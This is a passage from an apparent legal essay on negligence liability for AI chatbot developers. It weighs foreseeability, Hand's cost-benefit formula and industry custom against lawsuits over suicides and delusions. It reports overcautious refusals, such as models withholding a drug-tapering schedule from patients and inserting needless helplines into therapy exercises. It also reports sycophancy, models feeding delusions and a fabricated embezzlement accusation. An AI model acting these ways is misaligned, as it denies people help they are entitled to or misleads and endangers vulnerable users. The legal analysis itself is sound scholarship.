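One objection is that every harm is foreseeable if the categories are broad enough. This is largely right as a criticism of Abungu's duty rule. Almost any bodily injury that an AI agent causes will count as misuse, malfunction or misalignment, so foreseeability would exclude very few cases at the duty stage. The law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have argued that detaching duty from foreseeability is unfair and pointless, since people cannot take precautions against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still limit liability later in the case. That is true, but by then the developer would have paid for discovery and perhaps a trial.

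To decide breach, jurors need a narrower description of the risk, because they have to connect it to a precaution the developer could have taken. "Personal injury" is too broad to suggest any precaution, and a description that included the exact messages between Carrier and GPT-4o would be too specific to have guided anyone in advance. "Self-harm after long distressed conversations" is about right. An engineer could simulate such conversations for a hundred messages and count how often the model stopped recommending help.

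Proximate cause then excludes accidents unrelated to the risk. If a user trips over a charging cable while reading a recipe from ChatGPT, the model's tendency to flatter people did not cause the fall.

### What was publicly known, and when

A developer can learn of a hazard from its own tests, outside research, users' complaints, news of earlier incidents and lawsuits. It often publishes some of its test results in a system card, which describes a model's behavior and known risks. Allegations in a lawsuit don't prove what happened, but a reasonable company would at least investigate them. Research on a competitor's model can also count as notice if both companies train their models in similar ways.

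For emotional reliance, sycophancy and delusion, the public record before GPT-4o's release included these warnings:

- **1976:** Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that brief contact with a simple program could produce powerful delusional thinking in normal people.
- **December 2022:** Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them.
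- **March 2023:** The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot on an app called Chai.
- **August 2023:** The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis.
- **October 2023:** Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, including two OpenAI models, and linked it to the human ratings used in training.

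OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Much more followed:

- **August 2024:** In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI named emotional reliance as a risk. During early testing it had seen users write to the model in ways that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together."
- **October 2024:** Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's death.
- **March 2025:** OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with about 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though this does not prove that the chatbot made them so.
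- **April and May 2025:** OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable, and acknowledged that such behavior could raise mental health concerns.
- **May and June 2025:** *Rolling Stone* and *The New York Times* reported on users who had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, which acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

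When GPT-4o came out, researchers had measured sycophancy in OpenAI's models, but the link between chatbots and psychosis was still mostly a psychiatrist's hypothesis. A jury could reasonably find that OpenAI should have expected some users to become attached to a model that agreed with them too much, but still hesitate over whether the company should have expected a delusion to end in a killing.

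The position had changed by the summer of 2025, and OpenAI was still running and updating the model. Jurors can treat each update, and each month the company left the model unchanged, as a separate decision and judge it by what was known at the time. The system card also leaves open exactly when OpenAI's testers noticed signs of attachment. If discovery shows they noticed them before May 2024, the plaintiffs can argue that the company knew of the risk when it released the model.

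### Rare for one user, near certain for hundreds of millions

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of serious distress. The numbers in the last column are calculated from those shares and the total of 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
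|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its figures could change with its methods. The estimates also do not show whether the app caused the danger. Many of these people were presumably in danger before they opened it, and it may have helped some of them.

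The presence of suicidal users matters a great deal for foreseeability, though. OpenAI published the estimates after most of the deaths described so far, but it could have known without them that some users would be suicidal. A US government survey found that about 3.7 million American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. Any product that a large part of the population uses for private conversations will reach some of them.

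If a harm has probability *p* for each user in a year, and there are *N* users, the expected number of cases is *Np*. If the cases are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly 1 − e^(−*Np*). Suppose a chatbot's encouragement leads to the death of one user in a hundred million each year. With 800 million users, the developer should expect eight deaths a year, and the chance of at least one is about 99.97%. Chatbot failures are not independent, because users share the same few models and a bad update could cause many cases at once. This affects how the cases cluster but not the expected number.

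A developer can't fairly dismiss a harm as one in a hundred million, because it decides how to train the model once for everybody, and with enough users the harm is almost certain to happen to someone. That near certainty does not prove the developer was careless. Every large carmaker knows that people will die in its cars. Foreseeing those deaths obliges it to consider what it could do about them, and whether it did enough depends on what precautions were available and how burdensome they were.

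### Misuse and vulnerable users

Developers sometimes answer that the user misused the product, as OpenAI has done in the Raine case. Under product liability law, that generally defeats a claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a new Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles an hour on tires that were not safe at that speed, and one tire lost its tread. A federal appeals court upheld Ford's liability for failing to warn adequately. Ford had built a car that could go that fast and had marketed it to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to drive it at that speed.

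Foreseeable misuse does not always create a duty, however. Ramakrishnan quotes the *Restatement*, which notes that courts have not required car dealers to check whether their customers have valid licenses. He also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it would be implausible to hold the developer liable merely because its model made the theft possible, but he calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse.

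*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) may be the California precedent that helps OpenAI most. A driver using Apple's FaceTime video-calling app hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had described the danger of such distractions in a patent application for a system to lock a driver's phone. The appeals court still found that Apple owed no duty, partly because the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. The chatbot plaintiffs can reply that the iPhone did not urge the driver to make a call, and that confiding in a chatbot that offers to listen is an ordinary use of it.

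The users most at risk are often unusually vulnerable. Alice Carrier was diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school. Her mother's lawyers argue that OpenAI should have known that minors, lonely people and people with mental health problems would be especially likely to form unhealthy attachments to a chatbot that simulated empathy.

In the English case *Haley v. London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen had dug a trench in a London sidewalk and laid a long-handled tool across the approach. Sighted people could easily see the tool, but a blind man tripped over it, fell and lost his hearing. The House of Lords heard that about one person in 500 was blind, and held that the workmen should have expected blind people to use the sidewalk. American courts do not have to follow the decision, but OpenAI's figure for possible suicidal planning works out to about one weekly user in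 670, not far from the proportion in *Haley*.

A separate American rule, the eggshell skull rule, requires a defendant who is already liable to pay for the full harm even if the victim was unusually fragile. It affects the amount of damages but does not help prove that the defendant was careless.

### The harms now alleged

The plaintiffs' case on foreseeability is strongest for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had trained its models to recommend help to suicidal users, as ChatGPT did for Carrier in March 2024, so it had clearly foreseen the danger. The same reasoning applies less forcefully to emotional dependence, which OpenAI named in its system card. Sexual messages to children, which Garcia alleged against Character Technologies, were an obvious danger for an app that offered romantic characters to users as young as 12.

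If the relevant date is early 2024, it is harder for the plaintiffs to show that delusions were foreseeable, and harder still to show that violence against other people was. In the suits over the shootings in Florida and British Columbia, OpenAI can argue that a general risk of delusion or dependence gave it no reason to expect a crime. The families will probably have to rely on what the attackers wrote to ChatGPT, so their cases would become disputes about particular warning signs in those messages.

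Dangerous medical and drug advice is another alleged harm. The eight states that sued in October 2026 allege that ChatGPT gave such advice, and Carrier's questions about an antipsychotic are part of her mother's case. Doctors had described a possible example in August 2025, in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A 60-year-old man had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital with paranoia and later hallucinated. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning.

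A developer can easily foresee that some medical answers will be wrong and that some users will act on them. Ramakrishnan distinguishes a chatbot that invents plainly false information from one that offers a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, as a careful doctor's might. Context can make an ordinary question about a drug much more alarming. A stranger who asks about the maximum dose of an antipsychotic may be a nurse or a worried parent, but Carrier had already told ChatGPT that she was thinking about ways to kill herself.

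## How a precaution is weighed against its cost

A developer that can foresee a harm is careless only if it leaves out a precaution worth taking. The best-known rule for deciding which precautions are worth taking comes from a court case about a sunken barge.

### Judge Hand's formula

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly. All six barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore the previous afternoon and had no good excuse for staying away.

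The dispute reached the federal appeals court for New York. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be liable if

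B < P × L

Suppose a precaution costs $100 and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so leaving out the precaution is careless. If the precaution cost $5,000, leaving it out would be reasonable, even if the loss then occurred.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the danger was greater in a storm or a crowded harbor, and he counted the bargee's freedom as part of the burden because the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, in a harbor that busy, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

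Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces, defines negligence as a failure to exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances". Its "primary factors" are close to Hand's: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. The word "primary" leaves room for other considerations. Jurors may never see Hand's formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation.

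### Extra cost against extra harm avoided

Hand's inequality compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which makes sense only if the precaution removes the risk entirely. Most precautions merely reduce it. Economists therefore compare the extra cost of a precaution with the extra harm it avoids:

ΔB < ΔP × L

Here ΔB is the added cost and ΔP is the reduction in the probability of harm.

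Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, give an example with two parties. If neither takes care, there is a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss, so the expected loss is $100. The injurer could remove the risk for $60, and the victim could halve it for $40. If neither acts, both are negligent, because the injurer could have avoided $100 of expected loss by spending $60, and the victim could have avoided $50 by spending $40. But if the victim has already spent $40, the remaining expected loss is $50, so the injurer no longer has to spend $60 to remove it.

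That result is wasteful because the victim's $40 and the remaining $50 come to $90, while the injurer could have dealt with the whole problem for $60. Feldman and Kim conclude that Hand's test does not always lead people to the cheapest combination of precautions if courts apply it to what the other party actually did.

How much harm a developer's precaution prevents can depend on what the deployer already does. If a hospital's app already detects suicidal messages, a second detector on the developer's servers will catch fewer additional cases and may not be worth its cost. If a small startup's app has no detector, the developer's would prevent much more harm, and the developer could probably build one more cheaply than each of its customers could.

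### A safer design that was feasible

Product liability law has a related test. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement*'s volume on products, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. California's test of risks against benefits also resembles Hand's formula. Its jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan also quotes, lists the gravity and likelihood of the harm and the cost and disadvantages of a safer design.

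For a chatbot, the alternative might be the same model with different system instructions, an added filter, or different post-training. A plaintiff can point to an alternative the developer has already used elsewhere. Soelberg's lawyers make a similar argument, saying that OpenAI had built suitable responses for other topics.

Ramakrishnan thinks the design test fits some cases badly. A developer might release a model with a dangerous tendency because it tested too little, or its staff might ignore alerts about a user. Asking jurors for "an alternative design" would be confusing when the missing precaution was another month of testing or another reviewer. In ordinary negligence, jurors can consider those precautions directly.

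The *Restatement* accepts that a product could be defective even when nobody knows how to make a safer version, but only if the product is very dangerous and has little social value. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that about a general-purpose chatbot.

### A detector of suicidal messages

The following example shows how the weighing might work for a service the size of ChatGPT. Its assumptions are:

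- The service has 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate for possible suicidal planning or intent.
- A detector examines each user's conversations once a week. It flags 90% of the users at risk (its sensitivity) and 1% of everyone else (its false alarm rate).
- The detector costs $20 million a year, or about $400,000 a week.
- Preventing a death is worth $13 million, roughly the value that the US Department of Transportation uses when it assesses safety rules.

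There are 1.2 million users at risk. The detector correctly flags 1.08 million of them and misses 120,000. Of the other 798.8 million users, it wrongly flags about 8 million. Only about 12% of its flags are therefore right:

1.08 million ÷ (1.08 million + 7.99 million) ≈ 0.12

The detector is fairly accurate, but such a small share of users is at risk that most of its alarms are false.

The detector's value depends on what happens after it flags a user. The table compares three responses, with an invented cost for each flagged user that covers annoyance, lost use of the service or officers' time. The last column shows how many deaths each response would have to prevent to justify its cost.

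| Response to a flag | Assumed cost per flagged user | Total weekly cost, with the detector | Deaths it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline message | $0.10 | $1.3 million | One every ten weeks |
| Lock the account for a week | $20 | $182 million | 14 a week |
| Send the police | $200 | $1.8 billion | 140 a week |

To justify its cost, the helpline message has to prevent only one death for about every 11 million correct flags. That seems likely even without knowing the exact effect of such messages, so a developer that left them out would probably fail Hand's test.

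Locking the account has to prevent one death for about every 77,000 correct flags. It might do so, but it might also cause deaths, because some users would lose the only place where they were willing to talk about suicide. Sending the police would mean more than nine million visits a week, about eight million of them to people who were not at risk. Such visits can be frightening, and American police have occasionally killed people during welfare checks.

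The developer could reserve drastic responses for users whom a second check also flags. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, and that its errors are independent of the first detector's. About 972,000 correct flags and 80,000 false ones would remain, so 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the same song lyrics or crime novel might trigger both checks, and many of the users still flagged would not be in immediate danger. If people did the second check and spent five minutes on each flagged user, the developer would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers, which would be a heavy burden but not an unthinkable one for a service of this size.

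The marginal form of the test shows when to stop raising a detector's sensitivity. Suppose that raising it from 90% to 95% also doubled the false alarm rate to 2%. The detector would find another 60,000 people at risk and wrongly flag another 8 million, so fewer than 1% of the additional flags would be correct. That could still be worthwhile if flagged users are only shown a helpline message, but it would hardly justify locking their accounts.

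If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of *messages*, and its errors were independent, someone who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer that reports a 1% error rate in court should have to explain what it is a percentage of.

### The harm that precautions do

Precautions can also harm people. Perry (2024) imagines a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500. On the usual calculation, the driver should slow down. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and the delay deprives patients of $480 worth of care, the total cost is $530 and slowing down does more harm than good. Perry argues that the usual calculation wrongly ignores the patients. Similarly, a precaution that protects one chatbot user may deprive another of help.

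Gringras (2026) tried to measure this loss in medical advice in *IatroBench*. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios and had six language models answer each one ten times, for 3,600 answers in all. The scenarios included 22 pairs that described essentially the same case, once in a patient's words and once in a doctor's.

In one pair, a patient who has taken a high dose of alprazolam (Xanax) for three years has ten days of pills left. Their psychiatrist has retired, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five of the answers to the patient that Gringras examined, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave the doctor one every time.

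Gringras used other language models to score answers from 0 to 4 for omission harm, meaning the harm from leaving out information the user needed. He excluded OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the main comparison because many of its answers to doctors were empty. For the other five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse on average than answers to doctors. When a model not among those tested did the scoring, the gap was 0.22 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36).

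He also checked eight pairs against lists of actions that a good answer should include. When an action conflicted with the models' safety training, such as giving a schedule for reducing a drug, the models included it 82.0% of the time for doctors and 68.9% for patients. For other actions, the rates were nearly equal, at 72.9% and 71.2%.

These results are decent evidence that models sometimes withhold information from patients, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Gringras chose cases in which safety and helpfulness conflict. The doctor's version also differed in wording and implied that a clinician would supervise the treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main scorer, including for its own answers, and its gap fell from 0.65 to 0.06 under the independent scorer. With that scorer, most of the overall gap came from Meta's Llama 4, which gave doctors poor answers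 too. Gringras found no sign that models with more safety training had larger gaps, but five models are too few to settle that.

The alprazolam answers were also less negligent than they first sound. Claude told the patient not to stop suddenly, listed the signs of an emergency and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. Gringras accepts in a model answer that ten days is too short to come off the drug safely. A jury could easily decide that this patient needed help finding a prescriber more than a tapering schedule.

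*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark based on real medical consultations, also found that omissions caused most of the potential harm in models' recommendations. But a model can leave out a necessary test through ignorance as well as caution, so not all of that harm can be blamed on safety measures.

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder recount a traumatic memory in detail. They also used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which patients learn to question distorted thoughts, and 29 versions with more severe distress. Three language models scored the replies.

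The models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 for acknowledging what patients said. But in the most severe exposure scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, and two scored zero for following the treatment protocol. They calmed patients when the treatment required the patients to stay with the memory, offered false reassurance, and inserted crisis helplines into controlled exercises. In the cognitive exercises, one model's score for completing the task fell from 92% to 71% when the distress was more severe.

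Suhas BN and colleagues attribute the models' poor performance to safety training, though a model might also do badly because it knows little about a specialized therapy. The study used written scenarios, so it cannot show that any patient got worse. Its finding about helplines applies mainly to products that offer structured therapy. In an ordinary late-night conversation, an unnecessary helpline number is a very minor inconvenience to the user.

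Users could lose more if a developer cuts them off. Suhas BN and colleagues cite a trial with 210 participants in which the therapy chatbot Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also cite a review of 18 trials of mental health chatbots, which found small improvements that had largely disappeared three months later. General-purpose chatbots may not help as much as chatbots built for therapy, but a developer that locks out distressed users should assume some of them will lose something useful.

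Lawsuits give developers a reason to overlook these losses. A family can sue over a harmful conversation, but a patient who never received a useful answer may not know anything was missing. Gringras compares this with defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93% said they practiced it.

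Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would give developers more reason to make their models "clam up" about matters such as safe doses of common medicines. He concedes that negligence law can also make developers too cautious, because litigation is expensive and they face pressure to settle.

### Whether better precautions avoid that harm

A developer can sometimes make an answer both safe and useful. In *Defensive AI*, Gringras argues that models should give patients the full medical picture, including context, uncertainties and, where appropriate, advice to see a doctor. He would treat withholding information as a design defect, and he argues that the reasonable alternative design already exists because the same model gives the information to doctors.

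Gringras also relies on an older rule, in section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, about people who volunteer to help. They may have had no duty to start, but they can be liable if they help carelessly and that increases the risk. Gringras imagines a woman with headaches, failing peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. A chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes, so she stops worrying and does not see a doctor about what is actually a tumor, and she might have been better off if the chatbot had not answered.

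This argument is convincing for the woman with the tumor, since telling her to get a scan would have had little downside and might have saved her sight. It is weaker for the alprazolam patient. A doctor can watch for withdrawal symptoms and prescribe more pills, so the same schedule is more dangerous for a patient following it alone, and the doctor's version isn't automatically a safer design for everyone. *Defensive AI* also describes the withholding as systematic and built in by design, which is a stronger claim than the *IatroBench* results support.

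Suhas BN and colleagues would require developers of mental health systems to test five things before release: whether the system follows the treatment protocol, invents clinical claims, behaves consistently, responds safely in a crisis, and works for different groups of people. A model cannot pass such tests simply by refusing to help or by recommending a helpline in every reply. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could likewise count needless refusals as well as dangerous answers.

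Better design can reduce the conflict, for example by showing a helpline message beside an answer rather than in place of it. But it can't eliminate the conflict, because every imperfect detector will either miss some people at risk or disturb some who are not.

### Where the formula breaks down

Rough guesses were enough in the detector example because the helpline message imposed so little burden. For harms that develop more slowly, such as emotional dependence, nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a given change to the model would help. A jury can still ask whether the precaution would be worthwhile under every plausible estimate. If the answer depends on which estimate is used, the formula does not settle the case.

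Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures cannot gather enough information to make fine-grained decisions about new technology, and that the general rules of the common law usually govern it better. Juries also have limited information, but they at least consider one precaution at a time, after both sides have had a chance to obtain the relevant documents.

Other harms have no obvious price. The example included nothing for the loss of privacy when software scans the conversations of 800 million people, and any figure would have been arbitrary. A company that does the arithmetic Hand described can also look callous to jurors, who may resent the attempt to put a price on a life, especially if the company counts only its own costs. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could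 rupture when another car hit it from behind. Gringras says that Ford had compared the cost of a repair, about $11 a car, with the expected payments to burn victims, and had decided not to make the repair.

Some legal scholars think the formula misdescribes negligence altogether. According to a critique summarized by Competition Policy International, breach concerns "a kind of person", the reasonably prudent person, rather than a level of risk. On this view, if a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user, jurors could find the developer negligent for treating vulnerable people with indifference, without working out whether a filter's benefits would have exceeded its cost.

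General-purpose models create another difficulty because their benefits are spread over many unrelated uses. Jurors should count only the benefits that the missing precaution would have sacrificed. If they instead weighed everything ChatGPT does for programmers, students and translators against one suicide, OpenAI would nearly always win. For example, switching off memory during conversations about suicide would affect far fewer people than switching it off for every user, which would inconvenience millions who use it for work.

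### Diamantis's comparison with everyone who does the task

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes comparing injury rates instead of weighing individual precautions. An AI system would count as negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for humans and AI systems doing the same kind of task. He thinks comparing AI with humans alone would demand too little of it, and that comparing it only with other AI systems is often impossible because there are too few of them.

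Suppose people drive 900 million miles and cause 900 injuries, while self-driving cars cover 100 million miles and cause 50. The combined rate is 950 injuries in a billion miles, or 0.95 per million. A new self-driving system that causes 0.90 injuries per million miles passes because it is below that rate. Later, self-driving cars cover 900 million of the billion miles and people drive the other 100 million. If neither group's rate has changed, the combined rate falls to 0.55, and the same system fails.

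Diamantis claims this as an advantage, because the standard rises as AI improves and spreads. He also argues that the standard works even when there are few comparable systems, and encourages companies to release only systems that make people safer overall. In an interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he accepted that a company would owe nothing for a death caused by a malfunctioning car if its cars had fewer accidents than the baseline.

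Ramakrishnan objects that the comparison can become circular. If nearly all doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, that model's mistakes largely determine the baseline, so the model will almost never fall below it. He also doubts that courts could find a suitable comparison for general-purpose models. For example, if an AI assistant that runs a whole house causes a fire, it is unclear which people or systems do the same job.

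That second objection is especially serious for chatbots. A suicidal person who writes to ChatGPT might otherwise have called a helpline, seen a therapist, posted on a forum, talked to a friend or told nobody. These alternatives differ greatly in risk, and people in different kinds of trouble choose different ones. Driving risk can be compared using accidents per mile, but there is no similar record of deaths per conversation about suicide.

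Even with perfect data, the two approaches would lead to different conclusions about cheap precautions. A chatbot might cause fewer deaths than the baseline even though its developer left out a filter that would have cost almost nothing and prevented one more death. Diamantis would find the chatbot reasonable, but the developer would be negligent under Hand's formula.

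## Industry practice, technical standards and statutes as the measure of care

Jurors seldom have reliable numbers to put into Hand's formula, so lawyers also ask them to compare a developer's conduct with what its competitors do, what technical bodies recommend, what the developer promised and what statutes require.

### Industry custom

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radio receivers, even though hardly any company supplied them at the time. The tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that heard the warnings took shelter. Radios were cheap and reliable, and Hand, who later decided *Carroll Towing*, thought that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in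 the adoption of new and available devices".

Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, following custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. Custom helps jurors mainly because it shows what is practical. If three developers already end a romantic role-play when the user mentions suicide, a fourth can hardly argue that nobody knows how to do it. If no developer does this, that proves much less, because they may all be avoiding the same expense.

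Custom can matter in strict liability cases too. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver lost control of a pickup truck that lacked electronic stability control. The California Supreme Court allowed jurors to hear that other manufacturers also did not make this feature standard on their pickups, because the evidence helped them judge whether Toyota had struck a sensible balance between safety and cost.

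Outsiders have difficulty proving what is customary among chatbot developers because there are only a few large ones, and they keep many of their methods secret. A plaintiff therefore needs an expert witness, the developers' internal documents, or both. The radio host Mark Walters lost his suit against OpenAI, in which he offered no expert evidence on what a careful developer would do.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

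On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but when he kept asking, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling money as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either job, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

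Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, where a private plaintiff must prove that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was.

His lawyer, Monroe (2025), addressed negligence in one sentence of *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, writing that OpenAI had not denied being negligent and that negligence was a jury question in any case. Elsewhere he stressed that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made things up, quoting Sam Altman's remark that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth". But Monroe did not identify anything a careful developer would have done differently.

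The brief contained the beginnings of such an argument. Monroe complained that OpenAI would not say whether it had done anything to stop ChatGPT from repeating the false statement about Walters. But he used this only as evidence of malice, and a precaution taken after a complaint could not have prevented the original statement.

On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that she gave three independent reasons, so Walters would have lost even if she had been wrong about negligence.

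Cason's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors. Monroe noted that Riehl had testified the output was "very convincing", but Cason relied on Riehl's experience of ChatGPT making things up and on how quickly he discovered the truth.

On negligence, Judge Cason found that Walters had offered "no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have employed" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistaken outputs, and Walters did not try to rebut him. Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew that ChatGPT would make mistakes.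 Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took", which would be strict liability. She also found that Walters was a public figure and had not proved actual malice.

Finally, Walters had admitted that the false story did him no harm.

### How far *Walters* applies to physical injuries

*Walters* is of limited use to OpenAI in defending the suits over suicides and killings. A Georgia trial court decided it, so no other court has to follow it. Georgia also measures negligence in defamation by the skill and experience normal among publishers, which ties the standard closely to what the industry already does. In an ordinary negligence case, by contrast, a jury can find that the whole industry was careless.

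This difference affects how much weight White's testimony would carry. Goldman observes that OpenAI is so large that it "essentially sets its own industry standard" and will probably always meet it. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can be negligent even if it is ahead of its competitors.

OpenAI's warnings would also count for less. A warning about errors can prevent the injury in a defamation case, because a reader who doubts a false accusation does not think worse of its target. It does little to protect a user in a manic episode who believes that the chatbot is God.

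Cason's objection to strict liability does apply here. A plaintiff has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and the families suing OpenAI have done this. In Tech Justice Law's complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a man who survived a suicide attempt alleges that a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o more thoroughly and made it stop conversations about self-harm. To avoid Walters's mistake, Lines will need witnesses who can explain what such testing involves and whether it would have worked.

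### Choi's doubts about agreed practices

Those witnesses may disagree with one another. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that software engineers have long tried and failed to define reasonable development practices. They remain split into factions, with little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer. Choi, a law professor, supports negligence liability for AI developers, but he thinks a reasonableness standard works poorly where a field has no shared norms.

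He sees some reasons to expect more agreement in AI. The successful systems use similar methods, and relatively few people know how to build them. He suggests that a reasonable developer would have to know the techniques in common use, but would not have to adopt new research not yet well established in practice.

Choi tentatively proposes borrowing the standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. Under this "customary care" standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from accepted practice in their field, and a practice can be accepted even if most of their colleagues reject it. Choi argues that this would give developers room to try different approaches and make experts state their industry's customs in court, while still holding developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

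But courts defer to medical custom partly because doctors have long training, licenses and professional duties to their patients. Chatbot developers don't belong to a comparable profession. If the usual practice of a few competing companies set the legal standard, *The T.J. Hooper* would no longer apply to them, and each would have less reason to be the first to adopt an expensive safeguard.

Choi's doubts also apply less to claims that a developer skipped a specific test. Jurors can decide whether a developer should have simulated long conversations with distressed users before releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people, even if engineers never agree on the best way to organize a software project.

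### Voluntary frameworks

Courts have long admitted safety codes from private and public bodies as evidence of reasonable care, even when nobody was obliged to follow them. They do not need a consensus among engineers before they consider a written standard. Two such documents are likely to come up in chatbot cases.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, advises organizations on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Choi finds it too vague to define reasonable care. The framework lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measurements and acceptable levels to "human judgment". It also acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks reliably.

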